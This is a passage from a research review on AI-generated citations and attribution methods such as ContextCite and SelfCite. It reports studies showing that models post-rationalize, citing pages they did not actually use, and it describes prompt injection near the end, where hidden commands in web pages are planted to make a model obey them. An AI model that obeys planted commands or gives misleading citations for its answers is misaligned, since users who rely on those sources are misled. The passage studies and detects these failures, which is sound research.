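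Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had rated as poor. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, and they had no personal stake in the questions. But their task was to judge accuracy, which should have made them more likely to check references than someone who just wants an answer.

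People do not check citations much more when they choose the questions themselves. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Those who received citations checked them for only 9.8% of the answers. Checking meant hovering over a number to see a web address, which can reveal an irrelevant source but not whether the page supports the answer. People who got five citations per answer were more likely to check at least one during the session than people who got one.

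The rate is lower still in ordinary web searches, where Google often places an AI-written summary with links, called an AI Overview, above the results. According to Pew Research Center figures in PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*, people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

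Searches that produce a summary may differ from those that don't, so Pew's comparison doesn't prove that the summaries reduce clicks. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites better evidence, a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen which found that the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. With fewer clicks, people are also less likely to come across a page that contradicts the summary.

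Many searches are too trivial to check, so a low rate of opening links would be fine if people opened them mainly when the answer was wrong. Kim's participants did not. When they saw sources without an explanation, they opened a link for 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones. When they also saw an explanation, they opened links slightly less often for wrong answers than for right ones.

General warnings don't seem to fix this. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which ChatGPT's diagnostic advice influenced medical students about equally whether or not they saw a notice that it can make mistakes. Describing where a system tends to fail has had more promising results. The review also notes that most experiments record whether people relied on an answer, but not whether they doubted or checked it, which makes it hard to tell why an intervention worked or failed.

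### How often a citation supports its sentence

People who do open a citation may find that it doesn't support the sentence. The usual baseline is *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), in which human raters judged answers from four early AI search engines. They found that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences.

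Later audits have mostly used language models as judges, and their results vary widely. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, according to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). *DeepTRACE* (2025) also covers "deep research" systems, which search at length and write reports, and gives citation accuracies from 40% to 80% depending on the system.

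Two 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews reached very different results. Xu and colleagues submitted 55,393 trending searches in March and April and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted or conflicted with 4.1%, and the retrieved text did not address the other 7.0%. Some of that 7.0% may have had support in parts of the pages that the audit's program failed to retrieve.

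For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions in September. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with a citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice was to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

Part of this gap comes from the questions. The health questions averaged 44 words and often described a complicated situation, and support was less common for questions that demanded more clinical knowledge. The judges also differed. In a sample of 100 statements, Agnoli's classifier found support for 54%, while human coders found it for 67%. The 56.7% estimate corrects for this and has a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%. Even the top of that range is far below the 89% in Xu's audit, so a support rate for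 AI Overviews would mean little without the type of question.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran 1,000 prompts through models from the same companies. The citation immediately after a claim supported it for 30% to 46% of all claims. This looks worse than Agnoli's figure, but it counts claims without a citation as failures, while Agnoli's figure leaves them out.

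Many of the other claims were supported elsewhere, sometimes by another page that the same answer cited. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the system had found in its search but never cited. A user who finds nothing relevant on the page cited after a sentence therefore can't conclude that the sentence is false.

It is also unclear how closely accuracy is tied to having a source. In Amani's data, claims with no support in any retrieved page scored lower for factual accuracy than claims their own citations supported (for ChatGPT, an average of 2.84 versus 3.47 out of 5). But Agnoli and colleagues scored whole health answers against criteria written by doctors, and found no relation between those scores and the share of statements the sources supported. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as those with them. One possible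 reason is post-rationalization, where the model adds citations to an answer it already had.

Both results can be true, because an answer can make accurate claims and still leave out something important. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the health overviews lost, and stated errors for 11%. Checking the citations would not reveal the missing content. Some overviews had no citations, which was more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

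### What citations do to trust

Most people who see a citation don't open it, so its presence could affect them more than the source's content. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read text from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, including policies against inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Some saw reference links with the text and others didn't.

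The reference links made people trust the text more and made them more willing to share it. Some participants received invented or broken references, which raised trust as much as valid ones did. People who had links clicked more and spent longer on the page than people who didn't, but on average this did not reduce their trust in text with bad references. The increase in trust was larger among people with less education. It was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions when each was analyzed separately, so the effect may depend on the topic.

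Ding and colleagues also tested irrelevant citations. Some participants received recovered links, which were web pages that a search engine had matched to the chatbot's answer. Others received pages drawn at random from earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust by about 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, but random ones raised it by 0.27 points less.

According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random. The evidence for this is weak, because trust was only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. The analysis also treats the ten ratings from each person as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Li and Aral's experiment is much stronger evidence that bad references can raise trust. Its invalid references may have looked more plausible than the random citations, which linked to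 pages about somebody else's question.

When Ding's participants did check a random citation, their ratings of later answers did not fall noticeably. They seem to have treated the citation as a flaw in one answer rather than a reason to doubt the chatbot.

People who trust answers more do not necessarily accept more errors. In Kim's experiment, sources made people more confident in their final answer when Theta was wrong (from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 when it gave no explanation), yet people accepted fewer wrong answers. Even people who did not open the links accepted about 76% of wrong answers, compared with about 80% when there were no links. This small difference may only reflect who chose not to click, but it does not suggest that links made people careless.

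Kim's sources were all real and relevant, and anyone who read them could find evidence against a wrong answer. Li and Aral used bad references but measured trust, not whether people accepted false statements. To find out whether bad citations lead people to accept more errors, an experiment would have to attach irrelevant pages to wrong answers and count how many people accept those answers.

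## Testing whether an input really influenced the output

The audits of AI search checked whether a cited page supports a sentence, but a page can support a sentence that the model wrote from memory. A more direct test of influence is to remove the page and see whether the model still gives the same answer. However, removing one page or sentence at a time is slow, and it can miss the source completely when another passage contains the same fact.

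### ContextCite step by step

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, describe a method that removes many sentences at once. Suppose a model has read a long article and answered a question about it. The method treats each sentence of the article as a possible source and works as follows:

1. Delete a random set of sentences, giving each one an even chance of going.
2. Work out how probable the original response would be if the model had only the remaining sentences. The model doesn't write a new response. It assigns a probability to each successive word or word fragment of the old one, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole.
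3. Convert that probability to log-odds.
4. Repeat this 32 times or more, then fit a formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.

In symbols:

```
s1 ... sd   the d sentences of the article
Q           the question
R           the original response
v           a list of d ones and zeros: vj is 1 if sentence sj
            stays and 0 if it goes
f(v)        the probability of R, given Q and the sentences that stay
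g(v)        the log-odds of R:  ln( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) )

Formula:    g(v)  ≈  b + w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + wd·vd
```

The weight wj is the score of sentence sj, and b is the predicted log-odds when every sentence is removed. A weight of 3 means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the response by e³, or about 20. Log-odds suit this sum better than probabilities because a sum of weights can be any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

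To choose b and the weights, the method minimises the following, where n is the number of random deletions and v1 to vn now stand for the lists used in them:

```
(1/2n) × sum over i of ( g(vi) − predicted g(vi) )²
       + λ × ( |w1| + |w2| + ... + |wd| )
```

The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second, the LASSO penalty, penalises large weights and pushes the weights of unimportant sentences to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ, which controls the strength of this penalty, to 0.01.

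The penalty makes 32 deletions enough for a long article. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and the number of deletions needed grows in proportion to the number of those sentences, but only with the logarithm of the article's length. In one example, a model used a 98-sentence text to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica. The 32 deletions showed that two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and that the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

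To trace one statement instead of the whole response, the method keeps the response up to that statement and scores only the statement. It uses the same deletions for every statement.

### How well the scores predict removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. First, they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's log-probability fell. Second, they made new random deletions and added up the scores of the sentences that remained each time. They then compared the order of these sums with the order of the statement's actual probabilities, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the two orders are identical.

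The tests covered news summaries, questions about Wikipedia articles and questions that require several documents, with up to 1,000 examples of each. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat the four alternatives: removing sentences one at a time, measuring attention, measuring gradients and comparing each sentence's meaning with the statement's. Its results improved with more deletions. The paper describes the rank correlations as high but gives them only in charts. The correlations were lower when the method scored single words instead of sentences, perhaps because words depend more on each other.

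Both measures concern the probability of the original wording. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that these measures don't directly test whether the model still gets the task right. After a deletion, the model might become more likely to phrase the same correct answer differently, and the measures would count that as an effect.

### Two sentences that state the same fact

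Suppose a web page says in two places that the last boat leaves at six, and a chatbot repeats this. The probability of this response is 0.95 if at least one of the sentences is present, and 0.05 if neither is.

If two sentences on a page state the same fact, removing one at a time gives each a score of zero, because the other still supplies the fact. A user might conclude that the page had no influence, even though removing both sentences would make the response very unlikely.

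Fitting the formula to all four combinations, without the penalty for simplicity, gives each sentence a weight of 2.94 and sets b at −1.47.

| Sentences present | Actual probability | Actual log-odds | Predicted log-odds | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 2.94 | 4.42 | 0.99 |
| First only | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| Second only | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.47 | 0.19 |

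This is a better result for the user, since both sentences now stand out. But the formula is off by 1.47 on every log-odds value. It predicts that removing one sentence would lower the probability from 0.99 to 0.81, when the probability wouldn't change at all. No choice of weights can fix this, because the effect of each sentence depends on whether the other is there, and a sum can't represent that.

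Each extra copy of the fact halves the weight, to 1.47 with three copies, 0.37 with five and 0.01 with ten. With ten copies, a random deletion removes all of them on average once in 1,024 tries, so 32 deletions have about a 3% chance of showing that the fact matters.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their formula fails in such cases, and suggest holding back a few deletions to check its predictions. A rank correlation would be a weak check here because it measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. That is why it can look respectable in the two-sentence example, where it is 0.82.

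Shapley values are another option. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) explains that they average what a sentence adds across different subsets of the other sentences. They would divide the total effect of 5.89 equally among copies, giving 2.94 to each of two or 0.59 to each of ten, so the scores of repeated facts would fall much more slowly. But in Cohen-Wang's comparison, a common way of estimating Shapley values was worse at identifying influential sentences, especially with few deletions. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* studies how few model calls are enough to approximate all the one-at-a-time scores. That could reduce the computation needed for those scores, but both boat sentences would still get zero.

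### What a low score can mean

Besides repetition, a sentence can score low because the model learned the fact in training, in which case deleting the sentence changes little. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this unintuitive, because a sentence that plainly supports the statement can score close to zero.

One of their randomly chosen examples shows how hard such scores are to interpret. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, correctly answered that the Australian politician Sir Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party. The highest-scoring sentence in the Wikipedia article got 0.04, compared with 1.82 in an example about a musician. The model may have already known Askin's party, or the article may mention it so often that no single sentence matters. Deleting the whole article would distinguish these explanations. If the answer stayed probable, the model didn't need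 it.

Statements that follow from earlier ones cause a different problem. Suppose the article says that a man was born in 1990, and the response is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The method would probably trace the first sentence to the article. But when it scores the second sentence, the first is already in the model's context, so the model can calculate the age without the article, and the article's score is low.

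*Tokengeist* (2026) describes a method for conversations with AI agents that traces a statement to an earlier turn, then traces that turn in the same way until it reaches the original source. This improved the results of both ContextCite and attention-based methods. The attention-based methods found the originating event more often (89.5% to 94.1% on one dataset, against 83.2% to 84.5% for ContextCite) and needed one pass through the conversation instead of 64. However, these percentages measure agreement with a reference answer, not how well the scores predict the effect of removing the source.

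Deleting a sentence can also change what its neighbours mean. In Cohen-Wang's example, a text says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. The deleted sentence's score then reflects both the loss of its own information and the change in the next sentence's meaning.

The amount of computation is also a practical obstacle, since 32 deletions take about 32 times as much computation as generating the response, although they can run in parallel. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) tries to avoid most of that computation. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of weights over the input, and some are much more informative than others about what the model used. The method uses deletions to learn how much to rely on each head, and can then score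 new texts from their attention weights alone.

### Training a model to cite what it used

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use deletions to improve declared links. Their model writes each statement followed by the numbers of the sentences that it cites. To judge a citation, they compare two probabilities:

```
reward  =  ln p( statement | only the cited sentences )
         − ln p( statement | everything except the cited sentences )
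```

The reward is high if the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the text is not. It tests all the cited sentences together, so it works for the two boat sentences. Citing only one of them gives a reward of zero, because the other makes the statement just as probable. Citing both gives ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If the model could already produce the departure time without the text, every citation, good or bad, would get a reward of about zero.

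Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways. They had the model propose ten citations for each statement and kept the best. They also trained the model to prefer the best citations over its original ones, using about 2,000 pairs of documents and questions and no human labels. The best citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model could have learned simply to cite more. They therefore padded shorter original citations with random nearby sentences.

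The table shows average F1 scores for citations on five sets of tasks with long documents. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement and whether any were irrelevant.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to cite | 19.7 |
| ContextCite with 256 deletions, same model | 68.9 |
| LongCite-8B, a version trained on example citations | 73.8 |
| LongCite-8B, best of ten | 77.5 |
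| LongCite-8B, trained with the reward | 77.9 |
| LongCite-8B, trained and best of ten | 79.1 |

The first two rows are the most informative about influence. The sentences that ContextCite identified as influential usually also supported the statement, but the same model was very bad at naming those sentences when asked. Badly formatted citations may explain some of the model's poor performance.

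The scores measure support, so they show that a test of influence can make citations more correct, but not how often the trained model's citations are faithful. A model that recalls a fact from training and then finds a supporting sentence would get a perfect score.

### Citations that follow the wording

Wallat and colleagues tested for this kind of post-rationalization by planting short phrases in documents. They used Command R+, a model Cohere built for answering questions from retrieved documents, and real questions that Wikipedia can answer. The model first answered each question from five documents and cited them. The researchers then took a phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin" in an answer about the world's biggest penguin, and added it to a different document. The phrase alone is no evidence that the emperor penguin is the biggest, so the model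 shouldn't cite that document for it. Finally, the model answered again with the altered document among its sources.

| Document with the planted phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 12% |
| Cited in the first answer for something else | 55% |
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 57% |

The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but this figure covers one model and only relevant documents that the researchers had altered. It therefore measures how easily a planted phrase can attract a citation, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The percentages also appear to leave out the 30% to 37% of cases in which the original phrase didn't reappear in the new answer.

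Some of the citations may have been more reasonable than they look. A passage comparing the sizes of penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" could read as an answer to the question, which would help explain why the rate is so much lower for random documents. Wallat and colleagues also don't describe a control in which the model answers again without the planted phrase. A model whose citations vary between runs might have cited some of these documents anyway.

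The test also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken its answer about emperor penguins from the original document, then added another citation because the words matched. That citation would be unfaithful even though the answer didn't come from memory. Cohere's procedure may encourage this, since it has the model write an answer without citations before writing one with them.

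Khan and Bhuyan added a control to an existing test and found a much lower rate of unfaithful citations with newer systems, about one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Three search agents trained from a general-purpose model by rewarding correct answers cited no more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse. This makes sense, because the reward for a correct answer is the same whether or not the model used the page it cites. The researchers relied on free computing services, so their results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

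In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) examined whether a search agent's written reasoning draws on the text it has just retrieved. Two versions of one agent answered 48.0% and 48.8% of questions correctly, but a judging model rated the reasoning as making proper use of the retrieved text in 68.5% of cases for the first version and only 24.1% for the second. Adding rewards for faithful reasoning raised scores of this kind by around 14% over a comparable agent. A judging model can check whether the reasoning matches the retrieved text, but can't establish that the text caused it, so this doesn't replicate Wallat's test.

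*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses activation patching, which replaces some of the model's internal values during a run to see which of them affect the result. The researchers could make the model add missing citations and suppress spurious ones by manipulating the parts that drive citation. This method could eventually test faithfulness without planted text, but it requires access to the model's internals.

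### From requirements to generated code

In *Code Gradients*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo try to find out which requirements a model neglected while writing code. They use gradients, which measure how much the model's output would change if its input changed very slightly.

For each piece of the prompt (usually a word or part of one), the method calculates the size of its gradient for every piece of code the model writes and keeps the largest. Each requirement gets the highest value among its words. The model supposedly ignored the requirement with the lowest value, so the method automatically prompts it to rewrite the code with close attention to that requirement.

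In one example, a developer asks for a function that generates a six-character string with at least one number and a repeated character. The model's first version doesn't check for a number, and that requirement has the lowest gradient. The model adds the check when a follow-up message points it out.

North and colleagues tested this on 164 short programming problems with four models, all weak by current standards. The table compares the method with choosing a requirement at random.

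| Model | Solved at first | After lowest-gradient message | After random message |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder 1B | 3.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| WizardCoder 3B | 13.4% | 15.9% | 14.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.7% | 43.9% | 39.6% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 43.3% | 43.9% | 43.3% |

These percentages imply a net gain of 11 solutions out of 656 with gradients and no net gain with random choices. But some of the figures for random choices must be wrong, because the paper lists six correct programs that the smallest model broke after a random message, and that model had solved only five problems.

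The gain disappears when only programs that fail tests go back to the model. For three of the four models, a random requirement then did at least as well as the lowest-gradient one. If low gradients reliably identified the unmet requirement, they should have helped most here. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving the model a second attempt.

A second attempt can also break working code. The method assumes every program has an unmet requirement, so it often prompts a model to fix code that is already correct. One model had correctly written a function that adds up certain numbers among the first *k* in a list. When prompted to pay attention to "the first *k*", it started the total at the sum of those numbers instead of zero.

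For the booking form, a method like this might flag cancellation as the neglected requirement. It would not link the party-size menu to R4, because it combines the gradients for the whole program into one value per requirement. The study also did not include users, so it can't show whether such a warning would help a developer find the fault.

### From prompt words to parts of an image

The evidence from users is better for images, where a mistake is often easy to see but hard to trace to a word. *PROMPTCHARM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for people who are new to generating images. It works with Stable Diffusion, which uses attention to relate the words of a prompt to areas of the image. The tool shades each word by its total attention value. When the user points at a word, it highlights the parts of the image most strongly connected with that word.

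In the paper's example, an invented user called Alice asks for a wolf sitting next to a human child under a full moon. The image has an extra wolf and no child. Alice sees that "wolf" has a high attention value and that pointing at it highlights a large part of the picture. She uses a slider to halve the model's attention to that word, and the next image includes one wolf and one child.

Alice can use the slider to test the explanation as well as to repair the picture. A map shows where attention went, but a large value doesn't prove that a word caused a mistake. In Cohen-Wang's experiments, average attention predicted the effect of deletions fairly well for one model and poorly for another. If turning down "wolf" improves the picture, she has some evidence that the word caused the mistake.

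Wang and colleagues ran two studies, each with 12 people. In the first, participants had 15 minutes to reproduce a target image using PromptCharm, a plain text box, or a text box with an automatic prompt improver.

| | PromptCharm | Prompt improver | Text box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target (1 = identical) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Match with expectations, out of 7 (second study) | 5.9 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

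People got closer to the image they wanted with PromptCharm, but it also let them search for styles, adjust attention and repaint parts of the picture, and none of the versions tested lacked only the maps. Each person tried each tool on a single target, so the comparisons for individual targets involve about four people per tool. Participants adjusted attention an average of 4.3 times and rated the attention slider higher than any other feature. In the first study, 11 of the 12 participants also said that the shading of words was helpful, and one explained that it showed them what to adjust.

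Another participant, who was working without the maps, kept getting pictures of several penguins and didn't know why until they changed "playing" to "rolling". They concluded that the model had given too much weight to "playing" and said they would have seen this sooner with a map. They may be right, but one successful edit is weak evidence because image models often produce different pictures from the same prompt.

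*PrompTHis* (Guo, Shao and colleagues, 2024) helps users compare many such edits. It arranges a user's images by visual similarity and connects them with lines that show which words changed between prompts. If removing a word repeatedly changes the image a lot, that word probably matters, so the user's own history serves as a set of removal tests. However, users choose the edits themselves and often change several words at once, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one word.

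Guo and colleagues interviewed an artist who gave a real example similar to the offers box. A prompt contained the words "head" and "shoulder", and shampoo appeared in the picture, although nothing in the prompt called for it.

### Matches in the training data

When a model answers from memory, the source is somewhere in its training data. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match the output word for word. A user can click on a matching phrase and read the documents that contain it.

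A match shows that the phrase was in the training data, but not that a particular document led the model to write it. As with the two boat sentences, if 1,000 documents contain the phrase, removing any one of them would probably change nothing. The search can also miss documents that did influence the output, such as one from which the model learned the same fact in different words.

Testing whether training documents influenced an output would mean retraining the model without them. *Datamodels*, a method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe as closely matching their own, does this for smaller models. It learns to predict a model's output from which training examples were included. Each removal of training examples requires training a new model, which is prohibitively expensive for a large one, whereas deleting sentences from a prompt takes only one more pass through a finished model.

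OLMoTrace can still help users check claims. If a match leads to a reliable document that supports a claim, the user can verify the claim with that document, whether or not the model learned the fact from it. But the training data contain errors and fiction, so an exact match isn't evidence that a claim is true.

### Checking an answer and diagnosing an error

A correct link is often enough for someone who only wants to check an answer, as with the name field in the booking form. Traceable Text added its links after the summary was finished, but they still helped patients find errors.

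Wallat and colleagues and *How Do LLMs Cite?* both argue for faithful citations because some readers can't assess the documents themselves. But these readers are also the least likely to notice when a model has used the right document and misread it.

Influence can still be a useful clue to accuracy if a person or model also checks whether the influential text supports the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasoned that a statement is less likely to be true if the sentences that led to it don't support it. They gave Llama-3-8B the most influential sentences behind its own answers and asked whether the answers followed from them. The model was substantially better at telling right answers from wrong ones this way than when it reread the whole text. The experiment didn't test human readers, who might benefit less or more.

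The argument for faithful links is much stronger when users are trying to correct an output. If the model misread a sentence in the input, searching for text that supports the output may find nothing, but testing which text influenced the output can lead to the misread sentence and show the user what to clarify.

In one of Cohen-Wang's tests, a model refused to summarise a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake in New York. The researchers had hidden a string of characters in the article to provoke a refusal, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. They counted this as a failure to find the attack, but the model also refused without the string, so ContextCite seems to have identified the real cause. No sentence in the article "supports" a refusal, so a user could not have found the problem by looking for one that does.

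Faithful links have had their best results so far in finding hidden instructions. An attacker can put a command in a web page, and a model that reads the page may obey it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. The detailed results support that figure for the largest set of attacks, where it succeeded in 90 of 91 cases, but the rate was 90% for a set of 20 handwritten commands and 85% for another small set. Some of the misses involved commands that only slightly changed the response. One command was to mention a different kind of pool in an answer about a pool player, and most of the answer still came from the genuine article.

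Even a link to an input that really influenced the output may not be enough to fix an error. If an outdated departure time appears in two sentences on the operator's page and a tool identifies only one of them, the owner can correct that sentence and still get the old time from the chatbot.
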